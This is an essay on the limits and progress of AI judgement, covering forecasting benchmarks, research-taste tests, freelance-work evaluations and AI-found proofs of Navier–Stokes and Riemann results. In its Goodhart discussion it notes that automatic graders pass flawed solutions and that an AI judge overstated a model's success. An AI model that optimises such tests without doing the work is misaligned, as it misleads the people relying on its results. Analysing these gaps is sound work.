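The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. An AI that improved itself inside a data centre could check its progress only against tests. Reed cites a finding that, on a well-known programming test, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. If tests are that misleading in programming, a test of how to run a restaurant would probably be worse, and the AI could excel at it without becoming any good at running one.

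Reed draws too sharp a line between writing about a task and doing it. Court files, accident investigations and medical case reports describe real decisions and their results, and Lampinen and colleagues' network learned to experiment from recordings alone. But few of these records include everything the person deciding saw at the time, or the options they rejected without much thought. People also choose which cases to write up. A student of business who read every published account of a successful company would learn little about the companies that did the same things and failed.

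### Knowledge that no single mind holds

Reed also claims, more radically, that some of the data don't exist until someone acts. He calls this a Hayekian point, after the economist Friedrich Hayek.

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) responded to Oskar Lange, who defended a form of socialism that used market methods. Hayek granted that if one mind had all the facts about resources and preferences, running an economy would be a matter of logic. The planner would solve a set of equations. Under one of them, the rate at which one material can replace another without loss must be the same in all their uses. For example, a car factory might be no worse off giving up a tonne of copper for half a tonne of tin, while a cannery would need two tonnes of copper to make up for losing half a tonne of tin. Both would then gain by trading.

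But no planner has those facts. Hayek wrote that they exist only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" in separate people's heads. A shipper knows which boat will sail half empty next week, and a foreman knows which machine jams in damp weather. Hayek thought that prices let people use such knowledge without collecting it. When a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without needing to know that the mine exists.

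Lange replied in the 1960s that an electronic computer could solve the planner's equations in under a second. That addresses the difficulty of calculating, but Hayek's main point was about obtaining the inputs. An AI that has read everything on record still has no information about the half-empty boat unless the shipper records it where the AI can read it.

Dispersed knowledge already exists, and sensors, company databases and conversations with users could bring together far more of it than a planning board could have in 1945. Hayek's essay therefore mainly casts doubt on access, the first step of the five-step argument. Reed's claim is closer to a lecture Hayek gave in 1968, which described competition as a way of discovering facts that nobody would otherwise know. Before touchscreen phones went on sale, no survey could have recorded how people would feel after using one for a month; as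 with the two coins, somebody had to intervene to find out.

### Simulation, faster learning and wider use

Developers could try to simulate the missing experience. That worked for AlphaZero in chess, where the rules determine every result. But Reed argues that simulating a market would require knowing preferences that buyers haven't yet revealed. Such knowledge is partly a matter of degree, because a model trained on millions of customers' complaints can roughly imitate a customer, and that may be good enough to practise on. However, nobody can tell where the imitation is wrong until real customers behave differently.

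Another reply is that people learn good judgement from very few cases, so a system that learned as efficiently could too. Reed answers that efficiency doesn't help when there is no relevant data. He asks readers to imagine how well AI would program today if the internet had never existed, and thinks AI is in that position now for most other tasks.

The amount is seldom zero, though, because skills transfer from one task to another. A first-time manager has no experience of managing, but she has dealt with people all her life. The main disagreement is over how much transfers in AI systems. Reed thinks little does, and points to Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments for AI. The company says one engineer spends about a week building each environment to correct a single failure in a leading model. A reader of his essay objected that networks sometimes pass suddenly from memorising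 to general skill, as the clock-addition network did, and that nobody knows where the threshold lies for other abilities.

An AI could also be deployed knowing little about business and learn on the job. Reed doubts that researchers could tell which learning method was best without a varied set of real problems to test it on, as evolution had. But evolution's problems didn't include running a company, and people learn to run companies anyway. A learning method can evidently work on problems unlike those that shaped it.

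Reed accepts the last reply, that data will come from using AI widely. Customers would have to agree to share what happens when they use it, which would give companies with good records more bargaining power than they may realise. AI developers might also buy or build businesses to learn from. Reed therefore doesn't set an upper limit on AI's judgement. He thinks superintelligence is possible but will come through slow and expensive contact with the rest of the economy.

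### How to score a forecast

Forecasting provides the cleanest comparison of human and machine judgement. People and AI systems can read the same news, and events then show who was closer. The usual measure is the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Suppose Ann gives an 80 per cent chance that a central bank will cut interest rates by June, and Ben gives 60 per cent. If the bank cuts rates, Ann scores 0.04 and Ben 0.16. If it doesn't, Ann scores 0.64 and Ben 0.36. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25 every time.

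Exaggeration doesn't pay. If the event really has a chance *t* of happening, a forecaster who says *p* can expect a score of

*t*(1 − *t*) + (*p* − *t*)².

The first term is uncertainty that no forecaster can remove, and the second grows as the forecast moves away from the true probability. When the real chance is 70 per cent, a forecaster who says 70 per cent can expect a score of 0.21. One who says 90 per cent can expect a worse score of 0.25, the same as someone who always says 50 per cent.

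### AI against expert forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench continually compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Hindustan Times cites research by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues which found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. In the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 (lower is better). The institute's later *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extrapolated that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026.

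It happened sooner. In July 2026 the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news on each, and combines the forecasts of several models. Half of the score comes from questions about data series such as share prices, where a computer has obvious advantages. The other half comes from questions on prediction markets and similar platforms, many of them about new, one-off events. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on this half, which no AI had done before.

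But the two sides did not answer the same questions. The superforecasters forecast in 2024, and the institute adjusts the scores for how hard each set of questions was. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) points out that the superforecasters also had to work quickly and without teamwork, which is known to improve their results. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest, but this criticism seems fair.

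It also reports that GPT-4.5 often just copied the current market forecast when its prompt contained it, and that the correlation between the model's forecasts and the market's was 0.994. A system that copies a market price is using the knowledge of thousands of traders, much as Hayek's manufacturers use the price of tin. In *Not So Fast*, the company describes a case in which superforecasters barely changed their forecast about the US Federal Reserve while others reacted to the news, and the superforecasters turned out to be right. An AI that follows the market can't do that. However, FutureSearch, one of the forecasting companies, lets its AI bet where it disagrees with the price, and made 6 per cent on $100,000 between June and September 2026. Copying the market can't explain that profit, but the record is short and traders can be lucky.

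Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which professionals and AI systems do answer the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average score of a team of bots against a team of professionals, where zero means they did equally well:

| Tournament | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
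| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last difference is far too small to distinguish from luck. The bot team consisted of the ten best bots, and a team of all 274 did much worse, at −12.08. Four of the ten professionals also beat every individual bot. In the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest that ended in September 2026, AI systems took first, second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thinks language models are now close to the best human forecasters on social and political questions, though a year earlier he had written that they couldn't compete. He has been working with an AI forecasting company.

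Answering a well-formed question about the next few months is only part of judgement. A decision usually depends on what will happen *if* someone does something, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) describes how little anyone knows about AI's skill at such questions. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had tested models on conditional forecasts, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Even a good conditional forecast may not identify a cause. Suppose a forecaster expects a weak economy if the opposition wins the next election. Voters may turn to the opposition because the economy is weak, in which case electing them would not harm the economy.

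Nobody can rerun an election to find out what difference one change would have made, so the institute is using Freeciv, a computer game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing, and play on many times to see the effect. This lets them check causal forecasts, though only about a game.

AI and human forecasters have also predicted AI's progress badly. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems that year, and it solved one in September. Forecasting also requires someone to choose the questions, and Good Judgment found in its own trials that models wrote questions that had ambiguous conditions or depended on data nobody collects.

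### Choosing between research proposals

Scientists have to judge which ideas are worth months of work, often long before anyone can know whether they are. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. An AI model wrote 135 proposals. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher felt strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart. They estimated that other experts would agree with that researcher's choice 77 per cent of the time.

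The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time. Guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between about 40 and 60 per cent, so this is barely better than chance, and the top result may be partly luck. But Fable 5's score did rise with its effort setting, from 48 per cent at the lowest to 60 at the highest. None of the other 18 models scored clearly above chance.

Some of the errors look elementary. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of two proposals, models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, accuracy rose by 17 points when the researchers removed the question.

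The expert labels also have weaknesses. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. The labels also record opinions, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to something. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger collection of 1,099 machine-learning proposals with scores from conference reviewers. A model could train on far more cases with it, but would still be learning what reviewers think.

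AI does much better in the same field when a program can measure success. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that would reduce ten failures in language models that public tests already measure, such as deception and flattery. The agents could try an idea, see the score and try again, and their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

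### Paid work

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects, worth $144,000, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. By mid-2026, Fable 5 had reached 16.1 per cent, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The next-best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 8.3 per cent.

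Some of the failures match Smith's description of reckoning. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show remained flawed. Human evaluators found the flaws by opening the 3D model. When the organisers tried using an AI judge, its estimate of GPT-5.5's success rate was almost three times too high.

Many projects also require the agent to operate professional design software, which AI agents do badly. A low score can reflect trouble using the software as much as poor judgement about what the client wants. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

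### Does the lag follow the lack of feedback?

AI now matches experts at short-term forecasting, where every question gets a definite answer within months and developers can reuse thousands of past questions. It does little better than chance at choosing between research proposals, where there may never be a definite answer. The two experiments on AI safety research show the same contrast within one field, although they tested different tasks, producing a method and choosing a proposal.

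Freelance work fits this pattern less well. No program can reliably check a floor plan or an animation, yet the best score rose more than sixfold in about eight months. Developers may have paid people to give feedback on such work, as Reed would expect, or skill at programming and other checkable tasks may have carried over, contrary to his view. We can't tell which from the scores alone. Either way, the lack of an automatic check doesn't necessarily keep AI from improving at a task, though in mid-2026 people still did better work on more than four fifths of the projects.

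Forecasting answers Smith more clearly than it answers Reed. AI systems have caught up with professionals at forecasting new, one-off events, which should not have happened if deciding under uncertainty required a commitment to the world that machines lack. Smith could reply that a forecaster only states a probability and doesn't have to choose or take responsibility for anything. Reed can reply that forecasting is practice with feedback, which is what he says AI needs. His harder cases are decisions whose results depend on what the decider does. An old forecasting question can be asked again because the forecast didn't affect the outcome. But if a doctor delivered a baby ten weeks early, her records don't show what would have happened had she waited.

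People's judgement also suffers when feedback is missing. The safety researchers in TASTE agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time before they discussed the proposals, counting all ratings and not just the confident ones. So on most proposals there was hardly any shared expert judgement for a model to learn.

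## Has AI already gone beyond what people understand?

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, why language models had memorised almost all of recorded human knowledge yet had not made one new connection that led to a discovery. Patel said that even a moderately intelligent person who remembered that much would notice that two different things cause the same symptom, and would see a cure in it. In *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025), a post on Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen recalls quipping in 2023 that the models probably had made such discoveries but nobody had asked them. By 2025 Cowen was less sure, and Patel still hadn't heard a good answer.

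Patel grants the first two steps of the five-step argument, that an AI has access to the record and absorbs it, and asks what evidence there is for the third.

### Undiscovered public knowledge

The record does contain cures of the kind Patel had in mind. Don Swanson, who connected fish oil with Raynaud's syndrome in 1986, called them "undiscovered public knowledge", meaning conclusions that published findings point to but nobody has drawn, because nobody has read those findings together. In the simplest case, one group of papers links A to B, another links B to C, and none links A to C. In Swanson's example, A was fish oil, B was blood thickness, and C was Raynaud's syndrome.

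Such a chain suggests a treatment but doesn't prove that it works. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) describes the trial that followed. Researchers randomly assigned 32 patients to take either twelve fish-oil capsules a day or an olive-oil placebo. Swanson quotes their conclusion that fish oil "may improve tolerance to cold exposure", which is modest support from a small trial.

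*LLM Daydreaming* (2025), an essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, suggests two reasons why a model that had read both groups of papers might still not connect them. The first is that its weights are fixed, so it can't form lasting new memories, and Branwen knows of no person with anterograde amnesia who produced a major new idea. The second is that a model works only when someone gives it a task, while people's minds wander and may come up with an idea about something they haven't considered for years.

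Branwen proposes a program that would give models an equivalent of mind-wandering. It would pick two items at random from a store of facts, have one model look for a connection that isn't obvious, and have another score the result. Good ideas would go back into the store, where later rounds could build on them. Branwen's rough upper estimate is that this would make using a model 20 times as expensive, because almost all pairs would yield nothing useful.

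The second model, the critic, may be a bigger obstacle than the cost. A million papers make about 500 billion pairs. Suppose one pair in a million contains a good idea, and the critic recognises all 500,000 of these but also approves one bad pair in a thousand. It would approve about 500 million bad ideas, a thousand for every good one, and testing each one would take something like a fish-oil trial. In 2026, models were barely better than chance at choosing between research proposals, so even a critic that accurate would be hard to build. In mathematics, though, a computer can check a finished proof almost perfectly.

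### The discoveries of 2026

The discoveries came in mathematics. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) reports that Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, used ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old problem about sets of whole numbers, and that the AI supplied the main idea. In May an OpenAI model resolved a better-known problem, the Erdős unit distance conjecture. In October the company released 706 significant results at once, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

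So Patel's premise is out of date, at least for mathematics. Amnesia, one of Branwen's two explanations, was less of a barrier than it seemed, because models made these discoveries with largely fixed weights by keeping intermediate results in notes and messages. His other explanation has held up better, since the best-known results answered questions that people had already posed. Cowen's quip about nobody having asked also looks better than it did in 2025.

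Progress has been slower in medicine, the field Patel's example came from. In 2025 the non-profit FutureHouse reported that its AI system Robin had suggested ripasudil, a glaucoma drug, as a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Experiments on cells supported the idea, but like fish oil before the trial, it still needs to be tested in patients.

### A fluid that reaches infinite speed

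The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. For a fluid of constant density with velocity *u*, pressure *p* and viscosity ν, they are

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = −∇*p* + ν∇²*u* + *f*, with ∇·*u* = 0.

The left-hand side is the acceleration of a small piece of the fluid. The right-hand side is the sum of the effects of pressure, friction and any outside force *f*. The second equation means that the fluid can't be compressed. One of the Millennium Prize problems, each worth a million dollars, is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can "blow up", or reach infinite speed in a finite time. Under the official rules, an example of blow-up with a smooth outside force settles the problem.

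Most experts left *f* out because they assumed it made no difference, according to Scientific American. The Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa saw that it offered a way in. One can write down almost any flow and then choose the force that makes the equation balance:

*f* = ∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* + ∇*p* − ν∇²*u*.

When *u* becomes infinite, the force *f* usually stops being smooth. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes how the pair combined infinitely many layers of well-behaved flow into what Martínez-Zoroa calls an infinite cascade. By 2023 they had made a version of the Euler equations, which describe frictionless fluids, blow up in this way, but the force was still too rough.

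OpenAI's agents found a flow with a smooth force. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the flow as a vortex that spirals inwards and gets longer and thinner, like spaghetti. The terms on the right of the formula for the force, *f*, grow without limit but cancel so precisely that *f* stays smooth.

People set the direction. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's researchers gave groups of agents different versions of several famous problems, asking some groups to prove that blowup is impossible and others to find an example of it. About 100 agents solved the version of the Euler problem with no outside force in about 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They also used another AI program to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others. A group of about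 10,000 agents had a proof 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, and Quanta Magazine reports that the proof relied heavily on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been extending the same work with several companies' models, including OpenAI's. They announced a blowup of the Euler equations with a smooth force just before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's unpublished work, though it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models. Either way, the agents completed a strategy that people had invented, but they also had to find something that wasn't in the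 published papers.

Buckmaster called the first machine-written proof he received in his own project "the most horrendous I have ever read". He and Alpöge spent weeks reworking it, and he explained the key ideas by phone to Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles. Tao (2026) then summarised the strategy in a few sentences. Large, slow movements in the fluid amplify small ripples exponentially, and the ripples take over just before the blowup, in time for the next, finer layer to do the same. Someone who knows this can explain why the construction works and guess what else it might apply to, which they couldn't do from a proof checker's verdict alone.

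### Seventeen million lines about prime numbers

On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the points at which a certain function, the zeta function, equals zero. It places all of them on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions, and so limits how unevenly the prime numbers can be spread. If π(*x*) is the number of primes up to *x* and li(*x*) is a standard smooth estimate of it, the hypothesis implies that

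|π(*x*) − li(*x*)| < √*x* ln *x* / 8π

for every *x* from 2,657 upwards. There are 37,607,912,018 primes up to a trillion. The estimate is wrong by about 38,000, and the hypothesis guarantees an error below 1.1 million.

Alpöge started from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who proved a similar statement for a simpler kind of number system. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge replaced that technique with a long chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. In the letter that Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge writes that he combined two ideas in a simplified setting and found the right situation to apply them to, and that Claude then left him far behind.

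Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes one central idea, a conflict between how divisible something is and how large it can be. In the simplest example, a positive whole number divisible by 2²⁰ must be at least 1,048,576, so a non-negative multiple of 2²⁰ smaller than that must be zero. The actual proof uses far more elaborate objects to limit the size of certain sums over primes. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, explains that a zero to the right of the line would make those sums too large, so there are none there. The zeros are symmetric about the line, so there are none to the left either.

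Alpöge published the proof only as Lean code, and within a day the organisation that develops Lean had confirmed it was correct. A small program called the kernel checks each step against basic rules of logic. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that different people have written kernels in different programming languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to occur in the others. People still had to check that the statement at the top of the code was the Riemann hypothesis, which they did by comparing it with a standard version.

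That left a true theorem with a proof nobody had read. Alpöge admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his own account of them "might make zero sense". Over the next twelve days, people and AI systems produced a series of shorter versions:

| Version | Length | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge and Claude's code | about 17 million lines | A complete, checked proof |
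| Readable code by Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, with Claude | about 300,000 lines | The same theorems, arranged for readers |
| Compact code by the same team | about 76,000 lines | The same theorems, as briefly as the team could manage |
| Michael Rubinstein's account in ordinary mathematical language | 265 pages | The main ideas, with some steps not yet proved in readable form |
| Olga Holtz's note | 6 pages | A short derivation that leaves out one essential bound |

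Most of these figures come from Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis*, which also reports that Alpöge was joking when he said the written proof would fill 250,000 pages. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) gives the length of the note and presents it as finally making the proof accessible. But Holtz (2026) says in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* that she doesn't derive the arithmetic bound on which the argument rests. Two longer versions, written with extensive help from AI, are 1,687 and 1,155 pages long, and Root.cz notes that no independent person had reviewed them in full. In early December, mathematicians knew that the hypothesis was true and could follow the outline of the reason, but no one had yet worked through parts of the proof.

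It is harder to say how well Claude understands the proof. Getting the same theorems from a text less than half a per cent as long counts as progress on Wilkenfeld's account of understanding. But the original code was full of unnecessary material, and deleting it takes less insight than having a new idea. Claude's suggestion for the length of the chain is better evidence. It suggested about √*x* links for sums up to *x*. Alpöge thought this would astonish other mathematicians, although once he had seen the answer, he couldn't think what else it could have been.

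### Solving a problem and understanding it

Five days before the Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao warned that a company might solve the problem through a huge hidden search and add almost nothing to mathematics, as eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026) recounts. Three days after the announcement, he and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a joint declaration, which he reproduced in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but call problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding.

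The medallists reason that solving a famous problem used to be a good test of understanding because it required new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas until students could learn them from a textbook. If machines produce solutions faster than people can do this work, a solution no longer shows that anyone understands more. This is another example of Goodhart's law, with theorems as the measure. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) bases a similar view on mathematician William Thurston's statement that the purpose of mathematics is to advance human understanding.

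Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees about the purpose but not about the threat. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he points out that the classification of finite simple groups, which people proved over decades and thousands of pages, already exceeded what any one mathematician could absorb. He says that interpreting an AI's proof may also take a community of mathematicians. Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* gives another example from before the recent advances. In 2020 Peter Scholze, who later signed the declaration, asked for a computer check of one of his own proofs because no one else knew the field well enough to vouch for it.

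The Riemann proof supports both sides. People did gather within days to make sense of it, and AI helped them by shortening the code and drafting explanations. But Alpöge had to start learning his proof after a computer had checked it, whereas Scholze understood his own beforehand. The medallists also worry about a flood of such results, and far fewer people are willing to spend weeks on an obscure theorem than on the Riemann hypothesis. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Tao ranks three AI-assisted proofs, all announced on the same day, by how well people had "digested" them. He calls only the first human-readable without qualification.

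### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Machines have outplayed people at chess since the 1990s, and the game offers the best test so far of whether people can learn ideas from a machine that surpasses them. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tried to extract new ideas from AlphaZero and teach them to grandmasters.

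They looked for concepts among the network's internal numbers. When AlphaZero considers a move, it compares promising continuations with worse ones. If *z*⁺ stands for the network's activity in a good continuation and *z*⁻ for its activity in a worse one, a concept is a pattern of weights *v* that scores the good one at least as high at every step:

minimise ‖*v*‖₁ such that *v*·*z*⁺ ≥ *v*·*z*⁻.

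Keeping the sum ‖*v*‖₁ small favours patterns that involve few of the network's numbers. Schut and colleagues then discarded concepts that a weaker version of the network couldn't learn from examples, and concepts that human games expressed as well as AlphaZero's games did.

Four leading grandmasters first looked for the best move in positions that illustrated the remaining concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's choices and the continuations it had considered, without a verbal explanation. Finally, they tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four found AlphaZero's move more often than in the first round, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

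The experiment had only four players and a dozen or so positions per stage, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, and no comparison group practised without AlphaZero's help. Still, the players probably did learn, from examples alone, some of what AlphaZero had learned by itself. Hills, who thinks of understanding as an ability that is hard to pass on, could point out that the grandmasters acquired it by practice, as people acquire other abilities. Schut and colleagues kept only the concepts that a weaker learner had managed to pick up, so the experiment provides much less evidence about the ones they discarded. If AlphaZero has concepts that no person could learn, this method would probably have removed them at the start.

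### Are some truths beyond people in principle?

The physicist David Deutsch thinks no idea is beyond human understanding. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that anyone or anything can understand. His argument builds on Alan Turing's discovery that a single machine, given enough time and memory, can carry out any computation that any other machine can. A person with pencil and paper can do the same. If understanding is a kind of computation, a superintelligence could differ from people only in speed and memory, and people can increase both by using computers. Deutsch adds that believing part of the world is closed to human explanation is much like believing in the supernatural.

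In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can't lead to that theory. A monkey will never grasp what an electron is, and McGinn suspects that people will never grasp how the brain produces consciousness. The linguist Noam Chomsky similarly distinguishes problems, which people can hope to solve, from mysteries, which they can't. He observes that a rat can learn many mazes but not one in which it has to turn at every prime-numbered junction. Human brains evolved too, so it would be surprising if they had no such limits.

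Turing's result is not enough to support Deutsch's conclusion. The man in Searle's room can carry out every step of a program that answers questions in Chinese without understanding Chinese. Similarly, a patient person could check all 17 million lines of the Riemann proof and not know why the theorem is true. Deutsch can answer that people do more than follow steps, because they invent new concepts and then think with them. He may well be right, but Turing's theorem doesn't establish this claim about human creativity.

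The comparison with animals also has a weakness. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that monkeys can't even understand questions about electrons, whereas people understand the question about consciousness well enough to argue over it. People can also work around their limits in ways that monkeys can't. For example, students calculate in ten-dimensional space, which nobody can picture. McGinn can reply that being able to ask a question doesn't guarantee being able to understand its answer.

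It is hard to see what observation would settle this, because a truth that people can never understand looks just like one they haven't understood yet. The 2026 proofs provide no example of the first kind, since mathematicians made progress within days or weeks on each one they studied.

### An explanation that takes a thousand years to read

Deutsch's exception for speed and memory may be larger than it sounds. The agents that worked on Navier–Stokes wrote about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 100 billion words. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would need more than 2,000 years to read it all.

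Nobody has to read the whole search, because the proof it produced reportedly runs to about a hundred pages. A long search doesn't necessarily produce a long explanation. The first explanation may also be far longer than necessary. Alpöge's original code would take 16 years to read at ten seconds a line, eight hours a day, while the compact version would take less than four weeks.

But some theorems have no short proof. Suppose a formula could use the length of any statement to calculate an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof, if it has one. A computer could then decide whether any statement was provable by trying every possible proof up to that length. Turing and Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this for a system rich enough to include arithmetic, so there is no such formula. Some fairly short statements must therefore have proofs, but none short enough for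 a person to finish reading.

"Shortest" here means shortest within a given system of rules. Kurt Gödel announced, also in 1936, that adding stronger axioms can shorten some proofs enormously. New concepts can similarly shorten ordinary explanations, as algebra did when it reduced paragraphs of ancient calculation to one line. Whether an explanation takes a thousand years therefore depends partly on which concepts the reader has. Deutsch expects people to keep finding the ones they need. If McGinn is right, they might never find some of them, and the obstacle would then be cognitive closure rather than a lack of time.

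People can also divide the reading, with a thousand readers each taking a year's worth. This works when each part leads to a short result that the others can use without checking the work behind it. The group may then understand the whole even though no member does, as the medical profession understands medicine. It fails when every part depends on the details of all the others. People can keep only about four things in mind at once, so a lone reader might have lost track of the first century's reading by the time she reached the ninth, and more time wouldn't help her.

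An explanation that takes a thousand years to understand is no more useful to a doctor with a patient in front of her than one she could never understand. The same may be true for humanity if machines keep advancing while people try to understand their earlier work. If an AI produced in a week what took people a year to absorb, then after ten years people would have absorbed only its first ten weeks of work. They might be able to understand any single result, as Deutsch says, and still fall further behind every year.

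## How far does better understanding speed up action in the world?

On 11 January 2020, Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19. Two days later Moderna, an American company, had finished designing its vaccine. Regulators authorised it on 18 December, after Moderna had manufactured it and waited to see who fell ill in a trial of about 30,000 people. If the design had taken no time, people would have had the vaccine two days sooner.

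The argument's fifth step, that superior understanding gives superior power, depends on how often action is slowed in this way. An AI that understood immunology far better than Moderna's scientists might have saved only those two days. Or it might have had such good reason to expect the vaccine to work that a shorter trial would have been enough.

### Thinkism

In *Thinkism* (2008), Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argues that "not much" would happen the day after an AI smarter than people appeared. He was answering people who expected a "singularity", in which such a machine would design a still smarter one, and so on, until the machines had quickly solved every technical problem. In one version he quotes, the AI takes a few hours to work out how proteins fold, then emails orders to laboratories that make them. Two days later, a courier delivers the parts of a tiny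 device that can build more advanced ones.

He calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". He argues that no one could discover how cells age by reading everything published, because the necessary experiments haven't been done, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. A computer can simulate a cell quickly, but someone still has to check the simulation against real cells, which live at their own pace. Pinker later made much the same objection.

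Protein folding is a good test of the singularity story. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods, so computers could do a good part of what the story assumed they could do by computation alone. But AlphaFold had learned from about 170,000 structures that experimenters had worked out over some fifty years. Nobody has yet built the self-assembling factory that the story also describes.

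Kelly argued only against instant progress. He hoped that such an AI would make discovery significantly faster, but didn't try to estimate by how much.

### What runs short when thinking is plentiful

Amodei tries to answer this question in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields and works at ten to a hundred times human speed. It has no body, but it can do anything a person can do through a computer, including ordering materials and directing laboratory work.

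To estimate what these copies could achieve, Amodei borrows the economic concept of marginal returns, the extra output from adding a little more of one input while everything else stays the same. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring pilots. Amodei proposes examining the marginal returns to intelligence by asking how much being smarter helps with a particular task, and how soon a shortage of something else limits progress.

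Often the limiting factor is time. Cells divide at a fixed speed, and many experiments have to run in sequence because each depends on the last one's result. If doctors give women a drug in the twelfth week of pregnancy to prevent preeclampsia, they have to wait months to find out whether it worked. In other fields the limiting factor is data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that a superintelligence would do much better, except by helping to build a bigger accelerator sooner.

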